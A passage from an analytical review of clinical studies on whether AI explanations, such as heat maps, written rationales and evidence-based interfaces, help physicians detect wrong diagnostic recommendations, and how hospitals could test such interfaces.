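### How good the evidence is

The most comprehensive summary appears more favourable than these experiments. Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for models that analyse medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured effects on decisions or diagnostic accuracy, 23 (68%) reported a benefit, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

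But the 68% is closer to a measure of whether assistants with explanations help than of whether the explanations themselves help, because the reviewers accepted comparisons with physicians who had no assistant. For example, they cite the neurosurgeon study as a positive result because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, even though the prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of those 6 points.

The quality of the studies is also poor. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten as high-risk, so the ratings partly reflect size, and they acknowledge that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Small studies are still a problem, because one or two unusually good readers can produce an apparent benefit, and a true gain of two or three points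 would be very hard to detect.

According to the review's descriptions, none of the eight low-risk studies showed that an explanation improved diagnoses more than the prediction alone did. Several measured usefulness, satisfaction or understanding rather than diagnostic accuracy. In one that did measure accuracy, 28 clinicians assessed possible breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, and they were less accurate with the more detailed versions than with the simplest one.

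Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for explanations based on examples, such as similar cases or altered images that would have changed the prediction. In the strongest study they cite for this, 118 participants who were not medical experts understood and trusted altered images more than saliency maps. The evidence about physicians' accuracy comes from smaller studies, including one in which similar cases raised the accuracy of 16 readers from 78.8% to 80.9%. Example-based explanations are therefore worth testing further, but there is too little evidence for a hospital to prefer them for their effect on accuracy.

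Only four of the 51 studies took place in or near ordinary clinical work. One reported a significant improvement in diagnosis across three centres. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays of patients who might have COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

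## Do explanations help physicians notice a wrong recommendation?

A physician can't see how the model works, so she can use an explanation to catch a wrong recommendation only by judging whether the reasons it gives are plausible. This works only if wrong recommendations come with implausible explanations more often than right ones do. Some common kinds of explanation barely meet this condition, and clinicians have followed wrong advice even when the explanation showed an absurd reason for it.

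### When a plausible explanation is evidence

Suppose 80% of an assistant's recommendations are right. (This figure describes the assistant's record, unlike the 80% probability it gave the 58-year-old.) The physician finds the explanation plausible for 95% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a recommendation with a plausible explanation is right:

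$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{plausible}) = \frac{c\,a}{c\,a + (1-c)\,b}$$

$c$ is the share of recommendations that are right, $a$ is the share of right recommendations with a plausible explanation, and $b$ is the share of wrong recommendations with a plausible explanation. The table compares this assistant with one whose explanations reveal more of its errors.

| Out of 100 recommendations | $a$ = 95%, $b$ = 80% | $a$ = 90%, $b$ = 30% |
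|---|---|---|
| Right, with a plausible explanation | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong, with a plausible explanation | 16 | 6 |
| Chance of being right if the explanation is plausible | 83% | 92% |
| Right, with an implausible explanation | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong, with an implausible explanation | 4 | 14 |
| Chance of being right if the explanation is implausible | 50% | 36% |

With the first assistant, a plausible explanation should make the physician only three percentage points more confident. An implausible one is much more informative, but she sees one for only eight patients in 100. If she investigates all eight, she catches four of the 20 errors. With the second assistant, she investigates 22 patients and catches 14 errors.

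If $a$ and $b$ are equal, a plausible explanation is no evidence of whether the recommendation is right. If $b$ is larger than $a$, a plausible explanation should make her less confident in the recommendation.

An explanation of a wrong recommendation looks implausible mainly when the model relied on something medically irrelevant, such as the referring clinic, and the explanation is faithful enough to show it. If the model relied on a real finding with an unusual cause, such as ST depression from digoxin, the explanation looks plausible, so even a careful physician will miss many errors by judging recommendations on their explanations.

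Developers could estimate $a$ and $b$ before releasing an assistant by showing physicians its explanations for past patients whose diagnoses are known and asking which explanations seem plausible. They should not reveal which recommendations were right, and should give the physicians as much information about each patient as physicians would have in the clinic.

### Heat maps from a biased model

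Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the kind of error that an explanation is most likely to expose. They trained some models to rely on the wrong information. One model diagnosed pneumonia from signs of old age on the chest X-ray, such as low bone density, and its heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs.

The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings and X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Jabbour and colleagues supplied AI predictions for six of these patients. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with heat maps and 231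 saw the predictions alone.

| Model | Change in accuracy with the prediction alone | Change with the prediction and a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | About −9 points |

All four changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI. The figure of about nine points comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians who saw the heat maps avoided about two points of the 11-point loss, but they should have avoided most of it if the maps had worked as a warning. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient without pneumonia whom some clinicians diagnosed with it, even though the heat map clearly highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs.

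The maps had little effect and did not make the clinicians easier to mislead, unlike the explanations in the loan experiment by He and colleagues. One reason may be that a clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone still has to work out that the model is using bone density to estimate age. Heat maps also often miss the disease, as Chapagai and colleagues found, so one more map that highlights the wrong area may not worry her.

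Most participants were presumably not radiologists, who might have recognised the problem sooner. But hospital clinicians are likely to use such software, and an explanation that only a radiologist can interpret is a poor safeguard for them.

### Written rationales for skin conditions

A written rationale gives its reasons in words, so physicians don't have to interpret colours. The 2025 preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues, compared rationales with three other formats in two online experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The main figures from the published version, as reported in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match those in the preprint.

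In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was always right about ten and wrong about two. In the second, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' practice each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed as many as three diagnoses for each. The model's expected accuracy on these was 79%. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

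Each participant saw one of four formats. The prediction-only format showed the model's diagnosis and its confidence. The other three showed the diagnosis with a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images from the training data, or a written rationale. About half the participants made their own judgement before seeing the advice, and the rest saw it straight away.

#### Lay people followed the rationale either way

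Lay people's average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the assistant to 75.8% with it. The average combines very different results for right and wrong advice.

| Format | Change in accuracy when the advice was right | Change when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
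| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Across the two columns, the more a format helped when the advice was right, the more it harmed when the advice was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people follow the assistant more often without helping them tell good advice from bad.

The difference between 21.1 and 14.6 alone could be due to chance (p = 0.108). There is stronger evidence that rationales widened the gap between results with right and wrong advice (p = 0.032). Xu and colleagues also had three dermatologists rate the quality of the explanations. When the advice was right, poorly rated rationales still improved lay people's accuracy about nine points more than poorly rated similar images did, and about 11 points more than poorly rated heat maps did. People seem to have followed the rationale without judging how good it was.

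Compared with the prediction alone, rationales raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the advice was wrong. Accuracy rose overall because the model was right 10 times out of 12. If these effects stayed the same, rationales would lower overall accuracy whenever the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

#### Why the rationales sounded right

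Because of how the researchers produced the rationales, even wrong predictions were likely to get plausible ones. They sent GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, each photograph along with their own image model's diagnosis, and told it to explain that diagnosis. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of and nothing else, so it had no way to dispute the diagnosis.

GPT-4V also had no information about how the image model had reached the diagnosis that the rationales were written to support. If the image model had relied on a ruler at the edge of the photograph, the rationale could not have revealed it.

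The similar images had a related problem, because the software showed only images with the same label as the prediction. If the model mistook a mole for a melanoma, participants saw three melanomas. Showing the nearest moles too would have given participants a chance to notice that the photograph looked more like those.

Few of the rationales contained invented findings. More often they cited features that were only partly present or hard to see. In one example, the model classified an atypical mole as a melanoma, and the rationale cited the mole's asymmetry: "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Atypical moles are often asymmetrical, so someone who checked this against the photograph might well agree with it and accept the wrong diagnosis. A physician who finds real ST depression on the man's tracing might well accept the wrong diagnosis for the same reason.

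Even the dermatologists agreed only moderately when they rated the explanations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.42 on whether an explanation was correct and 0.37 on whether it was informative. A hospital that wants to estimate $a$ and $b$ should therefore ask more than one or two physicians.

#### How resistant were the physicians?

Wrong advice barely changed physicians' accuracy, whatever the format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise, and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a "firewall". The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the physicians' accuracy was already very low and could not fall much further.

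Without the assistant, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the photographs. They had no patient history and had to name the condition themselves, so this low accuracy doesn't mean they were bad doctors. A loss of 11.3 percentage points, as in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, would have left them with almost no correct diagnoses.

The resistance rate is also hard to estimate from this experiment. The 153 physicians saw wrong advice about 380 times. If they would have diagnosed 11.5% of those photographs correctly on their own, the advice contradicted a correct diagnosis about 44 times. Only about half of the physicians gave an unaided answer first, which leaves about 22 cases across all four formats, or five or six per format. That is far too few to show whether rationales made physicians easier to mislead.

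The physicians also left much correct advice unused. With the assistant, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, but copying the assistant would have made it right about 79% of the time. One of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time, so they often seem to have listed the assistant's suggestion second or third. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may have been a general reluctance to put any advice first.

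The medical students provide a fairer comparison, since they did the same task. More students than physicians were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as giving correct final answers only for images on which the assistant was right. The difference was 6.7 percentage points after adjustment for experience and other characteristics. Participants who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 percentage points less likely to be deferential than those who knew less.

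This measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge. A physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis but substitutes another wrong one can count as deferential. Suppose a physician ignored the assistant and was right 11.5% of the time. She would still have about a three in four chance of misdiagnosing every image that came with wrong advice, and would then count as deferential if she got any of the others right. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice. Further work should count how often people adopt the wrong diagnosis they were shown.

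#### Accuracy and confidence

The rationales did not make physicians more accurate than the prediction alone. Their first diagnoses improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with the heat map, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with the rationale. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. That matches the order of these results, but the 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and the rationale was not statistically significant. Compared with the prediction alone, the true effect of the rationale could be anywhere from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about four.

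Rationales may also have helped physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. Without the assistant, physicians' confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). With rationales, the correlation was 0.49. When the advice was wrong, rationales still improved the match, whereas the other formats made it worse. Rationales had the opposite effect on lay people, whose confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy when the advice was wrong.

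This could matter in practice because a physician who doubts their own wrong diagnosis may order another test or refer the patient to a dermatologist. But only about 38 physicians saw rationales, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the finding needs repeating. A study could also test whether doubtful physicians refer more of the patients they have misdiagnosed.

#### Advice before or after a first judgement

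According to the preprint's abstract, participants did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own judgement. The detailed results are more mixed. Participants who saw the advice first could later revise their answers with it hidden, while the others revised theirs after seeing it. After both rounds, the order made no significant difference to overall accuracy for lay people or physicians.

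Order did seem to affect deference. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first, though the increase was not significant for any format. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in the group with written rationales. Each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so that is a difference of about four people.

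Still, early advice could do harm. If the assistant's output is "melanoma" and it lists an irregular border as the reason, the physician may look at the border first and judge it more irregular than she otherwise would have. If she has already diagnosed a harmless mole, she at least has to explain the disagreement. However, research cited by Spitzer and colleagues suggests that correct advice may help less once she has settled on her own diagnosis. Whether an interface should require her diagnosis first therefore depends partly on how often the assistant is wrong.

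The experiments also used a language model from early 2024. A newer one would probably write better rationales and might describe the photograph more accurately. But if developers give the model a wrong diagnosis and tell it only to justify that diagnosis, better writing could make the error harder to notice.

### Experiments with faulty explanations

When physicians miss a wrong recommendation, researchers need to know whether the explanation looked sensible or the physicians didn't read it properly. Researchers can test this by giving physicians an explanation that is certainly wrong.

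*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, with software that recommends insulin doses. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the list of findings and their contributions, so that the number for one finding appeared beside another. Experts made sure that none of the shuffled explanations resembled an unusual but plausible patient. Clinicians chose a dose on their own, then with the software's recommendation, and then with the faulty explanation as well. Nobody told them that the explanation was faulty. The researchers measured its effect on the accuracy of the doses and the clinicians' confidence.

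This design tests whether clinicians notice an explanation that has nothing to do with the recommendation. A clinician who grows more confident after reading it is responding to the presence of an explanation instead of its content. Rejecting the dose because of the explanation may also be a mistake, since the recommendation could still be right. Ten cases can reveal a large effect but not a small one.

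To measure the harm an assistant's errors do, researchers also need to know how often physicians would make the same errors alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians interviewed a simulated patient by voice, with or without an assistant, and the researchers tracked diagnoses that matched the assistant's wrong suggestions. The unassisted consultations show how often physicians reach those diagnoses on their own. But a comparison with unassisted physicians can't isolate the effect of an explanation.

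A complete experiment would test both right and wrong recommendations, each with a sound explanation, a faulty one or none. Researchers would record each physician's diagnosis before she sees the recommendation. They would use cases that she can often solve alone, so that a wrong recommendation could lead her to abandon a correct diagnosis.

### Expertise, task and something to check

Jabbour and colleagues found that wrong advice misled clinicians, while Xu and colleagues found that it hardly reduced physicians' accuracy. Expertise is the usual explanation for resistance to wrong advice. Lead author Orson Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the advice against her training, whereas a lay person may form an opinion from the explanation itself. This fits the large losses in accuracy among lay people and the difference between physicians and students. But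 the biased chest X-ray models misled trained clinicians, so medical training alone isn't enough protection. Resistance probably depends on whether the physician knows enough about the particular error to recognise it. For example, a cardiologist who knows what digoxin does to an ECG may still miss a sign of age on a chest X-ray.

The task also affects what an experiment can detect. A lay person who correctly doubts "melanoma" becomes more accurate by resisting the advice, because he has only one other answer to choose, whereas a physician who correctly doubts "Lyme disease" still has to identify the right condition from dozens of others. If she can't, resisting the advice doesn't make her more accurate. The hospital clinicians judged only three conditions and had the patient's history and test results, so they would probably have made more correct diagnoses on their own, which a biased model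 could then overturn.

The content of an explanation also affects whether people notice an error. Heat maps gave clinicians little they could check. Rationales for skin diagnoses named features that anyone could look for, but lay people did worse with these rationales when the advice was wrong. Checking for a feature helps people notice an error only if the feature tends to be absent when the recommendation is wrong. Irregular borders, for example, are common in both melanomas and atypical moles, so finding one does little to distinguish them.

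Xu and colleagues noticed that people tended to do better than the model when a photograph contained atypical signs or something unexpected, while the model did better with subtle signs of disease. An explanation might therefore help physicians catch more errors if it showed what the model had not taken into account, because they may be able to supply the missing information.

When an assistant diagnoses narrowed coronary arteries from a treadmill test, a physician can easily check an explanation such as "ST depression of 2 mm", but digoxin can also lower the ST segment. Suppose the assistant makes 20 errors in every 100 recommendations, and drugs like digoxin cause six of them. A physician who checks every tracing will find real ST depression in those six patients and catch none of the six errors. If the explanation instead includes "This model does not use medication lists", she has a reason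 to check the patients' medications and can find the drug in all six cases. Some patients with narrowed arteries will also be taking these drugs, so finding one doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong, but she can use it to identify patients who need a test that doesn't depend on the ST segment.

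## Which interface designs make physicians check rather than defer?

A physician can accept the assistant's 80% figure without opening its explanation, or read only until she finds a reason she agrees with. Some designers therefore change what she does or sees before she can accept the advice. The simplest change is to ask for her own diagnosis first, but this has had disappointing results with clinicians. Making each of the assistant's claims quick to check looks more promising.

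### Asking for her diagnosis first

Asking physicians for a diagnosis before showing them the assistant's keeps its answer from influencing how they read the tracing. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts automatic acceptance of the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forcing designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 lay people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

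Experts may respond differently because they have their own habits for reading a scan. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's findings from the start. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the software's, and could then revise them.

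| | Saw the advice at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the software had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the software was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the software was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Called the advice useful | 36% of X-rays | 17% of X-rays |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree. Judging first seems to have made participants follow the software less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they changed their answer only about 5% of the time. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion about findings the software hadn't flagged (6% vs. 11%). With 19 participants, differences of a few points are uncertain. For findings that need immediate treatment, the order hardly mattered, perhaps because the radiologists examined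 those carefully anyway.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an assistant starts to fail. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the software was 96% accurate. Its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then for 60%, 50% and finally none. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice.

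In the last block, the group that judged first got 52.1% right, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the advice first. There were only two possible answers and the advice was always wrong, so the group that judged first agreed with wrong advice almost half the time. Their unaided answers were as accurate as before, but they were less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the reported 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the software. Only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability before anyone asked about it.

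*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In the skin experiments by Xu and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

Having physicians judge a case before they see the AI's analysis can also take longer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a GPT-4 system's analysis before or after writing their own. Overall scores were similar, at 85% for those who saw the analysis first and 82% for those who judged first, but the analysis-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Judging first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions,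 the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. The study had no planted errors, so it couldn't show whether judging first helped physicians resist wrong advice.

Everett and colleagues also found that the system copied the physicians, as models did in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues. Physicians who diagnosed the case first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in a sample of 29 such cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. An interface that asks for a physician's diagnosis should therefore store it without sending it to the model.

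Patients may prefer that the physician judge first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read descriptions of consultations were wary of diagnostic AI, except when the physician used it only after making her own assessment.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. Most assistants give an answer and explain why it is correct, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". With an evaluative assistant, the physician chooses a diagnosis to examine, such as chest wall pain, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. She can then do the same for coronary disease, or ask which findings favour one over the other. The software doesn't need to give an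 answer. It may suggest diagnoses or rule out unlikely ones, but she decides which to explore.

An ordinary ranked differential also shows several diagnoses, but it puts one of them first. Radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues often chose the top diagnosis even when it was wrong. With an evaluative assistant, they could have asked about a diagnosis that wasn't on the list, such as the melanoma in the woman with the eye mass. But they would have had to think of melanoma themselves, so the design works best for physicians who already suspect the right disease.

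One way to calculate the evidence is the weight of evidence, which *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) uses in a tool for skin cancer images. It compares how common a finding $e$ is in people with and without a disease $h$:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of patients with coronary disease have ST depression like this man's, and 15% of those without the disease do. The ratio is 4, and the weight is its natural logarithm, 1.39. Among patients on digoxin the figures might be 70% and 50%, which gives a ratio of 1.4 and a weight of only 0.34. The same finding is then much weaker evidence of coronary disease, but the screen will show this only if the software takes digoxin into account.

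*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared this evaluative design with a recommendation plus an explanation, and with an explanation alone. In two experiments, people made more accurate decisions and over-relied on the AI less with the evaluative design than with a recommendation, but they rejected correct advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) notes that the design didn't increase decision time in that work, but its own experiment found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants paid little attention to the evidence.

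*From Evidence to Decision* also reports that participants focused more on the evidence than on their own background knowledge. That could be a drawback in medicine, where a physician may need that knowledge to catch an error like the one about digoxin.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians used a system that recommends treatments, and those who found it most useful treated its output as one more piece of data to consider alongside their own assessment. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians who thought aloud used separate pieces of AI information to interpret measurements, judge the patient's overall state and test their treatment plans. These observations of how clinicians work don't show that the designs improve diagnosis.

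### Linking each claim to its source

*AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This may explain why heat maps do so little to reduce it. A physician has to read the X-ray herself to check a bright patch over the heart, but she can check "ST depression of 2 mm" in a few seconds if clicking on it opens the ECG tracing at that beat.

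Each claim should link to the evidence that could prove it wrong. A finding on a scan should link to the region at full resolution, without the colour overlay. A laboratory result should link to the value, its unit and the time of the sample. A general medical claim should link to the study passage that supports it and to the kinds of patients the study excluded.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues built a prototype that showed studies supporting or undermining a suggestion instead of explaining how the model worked. They chose this design because they had noticed that clinicians often check each other's suggestions against the literature. But a physician can't tell from a study that the assistant read the wrong ECG, so the physician also needs links to the patient's data.

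### AICare

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, an interface with many such links. AICare predicts dialysis patients' risk of death within a year and pregnant women's risk of preterm birth. It plots the patient's risk over successive visits and lists the factors behind it. When a clinician clicks on a factor, such as albumin, its history appears on the same chart. A language model adds a written summary.

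Sixteen clinicians at three Chinese hospital departments each assessed five patients with AICare and five with a static record. The accuracy comparison covered only eight of them, all from one kidney department. They got 29 of 40 assessments right (72.5%) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone was right about eight of the ten patients (80%), so the clinicians would have done slightly better by copying it.

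Screen recordings of 12 participants suggest that junior and senior clinicians used the tool differently. Junior clinicians mostly used it to organise their analysis, starting from the risk curve. Senior clinicians tested the tool's logic, inspecting points on the curve about three and a half times as often as juniors did and moving between past trends and current values about four times as often. One chief physician distrusted the model because it gave cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, a high weight that she thought contradicted conventional knowledge.

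This checking may have slowed the seniors down. They averaged 132 seconds per patient with AICare and 114 without it, while juniors averaged 75 with it and 111 without. Neither difference was significant. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among five seniors and fell from 73.3% to 60% among three juniors. The fall would fit the idea that juniors checked too little, but it amounts to two assessments out of 15. The grouping is also unclear, because the paper defines juniors as having at most five years of experience but lists only one such participant in that department.

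Clinicians were significantly more confident with AICare but not significantly more accurate. Being able to inspect the data may have reassured them whether or not the prediction was right. Inspecting the data did expose some errors. For example, a chief physician noticed that the written summary listed "digestive system disease" as a risk factor for a patient whose value for it was zero. Zhu and colleagues recommend linking each statement in the summary to the data behind it, so that clinicians can find such mistakes without searching.

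### Showing uncertainty or withholding the answer

Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators to help physicians notice when a system is failing. How an interface presents uncertainty can matter more than the number itself. Fogliato and colleagues' software showed its confidence in each finding as a percentage and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the advice immediately reported 20% of findings with a confidence of 55% to 59%, but 48% of those at 60% to 65%. A few points of confidence can hardly justify such a jump, so the triangle seems to have influenced radiologists more than the percentage beside it. The rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%, among radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the advice.

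Labeling 61% "disease" and 59% "no disease" hides how uncertain both predictions are. Developers could leave predictions in a middle range unlabeled, or have the assistant give no answer for patients unlike those in the training data.

Suppose an assistant is wrong about 20 of 100 patients, and 10 of those errors are among 20 unfamiliar patients. If it withholds its answers for those 20, the error rate among its remaining answers falls from 20% to 12.5%. The physician must then diagnose the 20 without help, which benefits those patients only if she does better alone than with advice that is wrong half the time. She also loses any time the advice would have saved.

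The software also has to detect when a patient is unlike those it was trained on. It can measure how much his data differ from the training data, but if the model has no input for drugs, this measure won't flag him for taking digoxin. Developers would need a separate rule that checks his medication list. The Dutch clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues opposed blocking predictions outright, so a reasonable compromise is to show the reason for withholding the prediction in its place and let the physician ask to see it anyway.

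### Explaining on request, or only when they disagree

Showing explanations only on request saves time for physicians who don't need them. Requiring physicians to ask for the advice itself can also act as a forcing function. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research in which advice that was given on request or loaded slowly reduced reliance and improved performance, but made decisions take longer.

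In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, a third of the physicians who made their own judgment before seeing the system's analysis asked it nothing beyond the required steps, compared with 11% of those who saw the analysis first. Interfaces therefore need to show warnings about missing data without waiting for physicians to ask.

An interface could instead show an explanation only if the physician's diagnosis differs from the assistant's. Everett and colleagues' system came close to this. It summarized where the two agreed and disagreed, and critiqued both. Limiting explanations to disagreements focuses the physician's time on cases in which at least one of the two is wrong. But if both mistake a drug effect for coronary disease, the interface won't prompt her to look again.

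Fogliato and colleagues also suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they contradict a confident prediction about a critical finding. This would make them think about the disagreement, but it would make accepting the advice quicker than rejecting it. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of agreements would reduce that imbalance.

### An old ECG

Suppose the physician treating the 58-year-old uses an interface that combines several of these designs. She first enters her own estimate of the probability of coronary disease, which is 50% because he takes digoxin. The assistant then shows its estimate of 80%, with the findings for and against the disease. The strongest finding in favour is "ST segment level at rest, 2 mm depression at peak exercise", which implies that exercise caused the whole change.

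The physician types, "Which resting ECG did you use?" The assistant opens a tracing from 14 months ago, before the patient started digoxin. This morning's tracing, recorded before he stepped onto the treadmill, already shows 1 mm of ST depression. She tells the assistant to use this morning's tracing. It replies that it can't give a reliable probability, because its training data included only three patients with ST depression at rest, and that it doesn't use medication lists. She orders a scan of his coronary arteries instead.

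The physician's first estimate gave her reason to question the model's 80%, but the dated link exposed the mistake. Without that link, a list of attributions would still have been faithful and plausible, because the model did rely on the change from rest to exercise. If she had entered 85%, an interface that gave explanations only when she and the model disagreed would probably have shown her nothing. The date of each ECG should therefore appear on the first screen.

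### A test before adoption

A hospital can test whether an interface helps its own physicians by giving them past cases in which some of the AI's suggestions are deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes such a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was advice from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

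To test whether physicians check the assistant's diagnoses, the hospital should use errors the assistant really makes. It could select past patients the assistant misdiagnosed, or run the assistant on an outdated ECG and keep the result. Physicians then see the explanation that would accompany such an error in practice. If the testers only change the diagnosis on the screen, they have to invent an explanation, which may be easier or harder to recognize as wrong than the assistant's own.

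It also helps to prepare some cases in two versions, one with correct AI advice and one with wrong advice, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* did for breast imaging. Residents chose the right management in 84.0% of assessments when the AI's risk estimate was correct and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. If different physicians see the two versions, the hospital can separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case.

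Each physician should diagnose half the cases with the prediction alone and half with the full interface, in random order. Recording a diagnosis before the advice appears lets the hospital calculate the adoption rate and the resistance rate. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reports an ECG study in which 21 medical professionals each read 20 tracings before and after seeing simulated advice. To learn whether asking for a first diagnosis helps, the hospital also needs a group that sees the advice straight away, so it can compare the groups' final accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

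Suppose 20 physicians each diagnose 40 patients and get wrong advice on ten of them. If the physicians would be right alone about 70% of the time, the wrong advice contradicts a correct diagnosis about 140 times, or 70 times in each format. If they resist it 60% of the time with the interface and 40% with the prediction alone, the gain is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 36. Differences between physicians would widen the interval further. A small hospital could therefore detect a large effect but would need to pool results with other hospitals to detect a modest one.

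The assistant will be wrong more often in the test than in the clinic because the test includes planted errors, so the hospital should combine the two rates with the assistant's usual error rate to estimate the effect on accuracy. It should also measure the time from opening each case to the final diagnosis, and decide beforehand how much extra time it will accept. An extra minute per patient adds 20 minutes to a clinic of 20 patients.

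Once the assistant is in use, the hospital should review the questions physicians ask and the recommendations they override. Frequent questions about the date of an ECG suggest that physicians can't see it easily. A sudden rise in overrides for one group of patients may reveal a fault that no single physician has seen often enough to recognise. Few overrides could mean that the assistant is accurate or that nobody is checking it, so reviewers should compare the overridden recommendations and a random sample of the accepted ones with the patients' eventual diagnoses. They need the sample because the override log doesn't include cases where a physician followed wrong advice.

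## Is validation enough without explanations?

Some researchers argue that an assistant needs no explanation function if trials have shown it to be accurate and safe. Holm (2023) calls this the Validation View in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the opposing Explanation View, a clinician also needs to understand why the assistant produced a particular output. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the dispute and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

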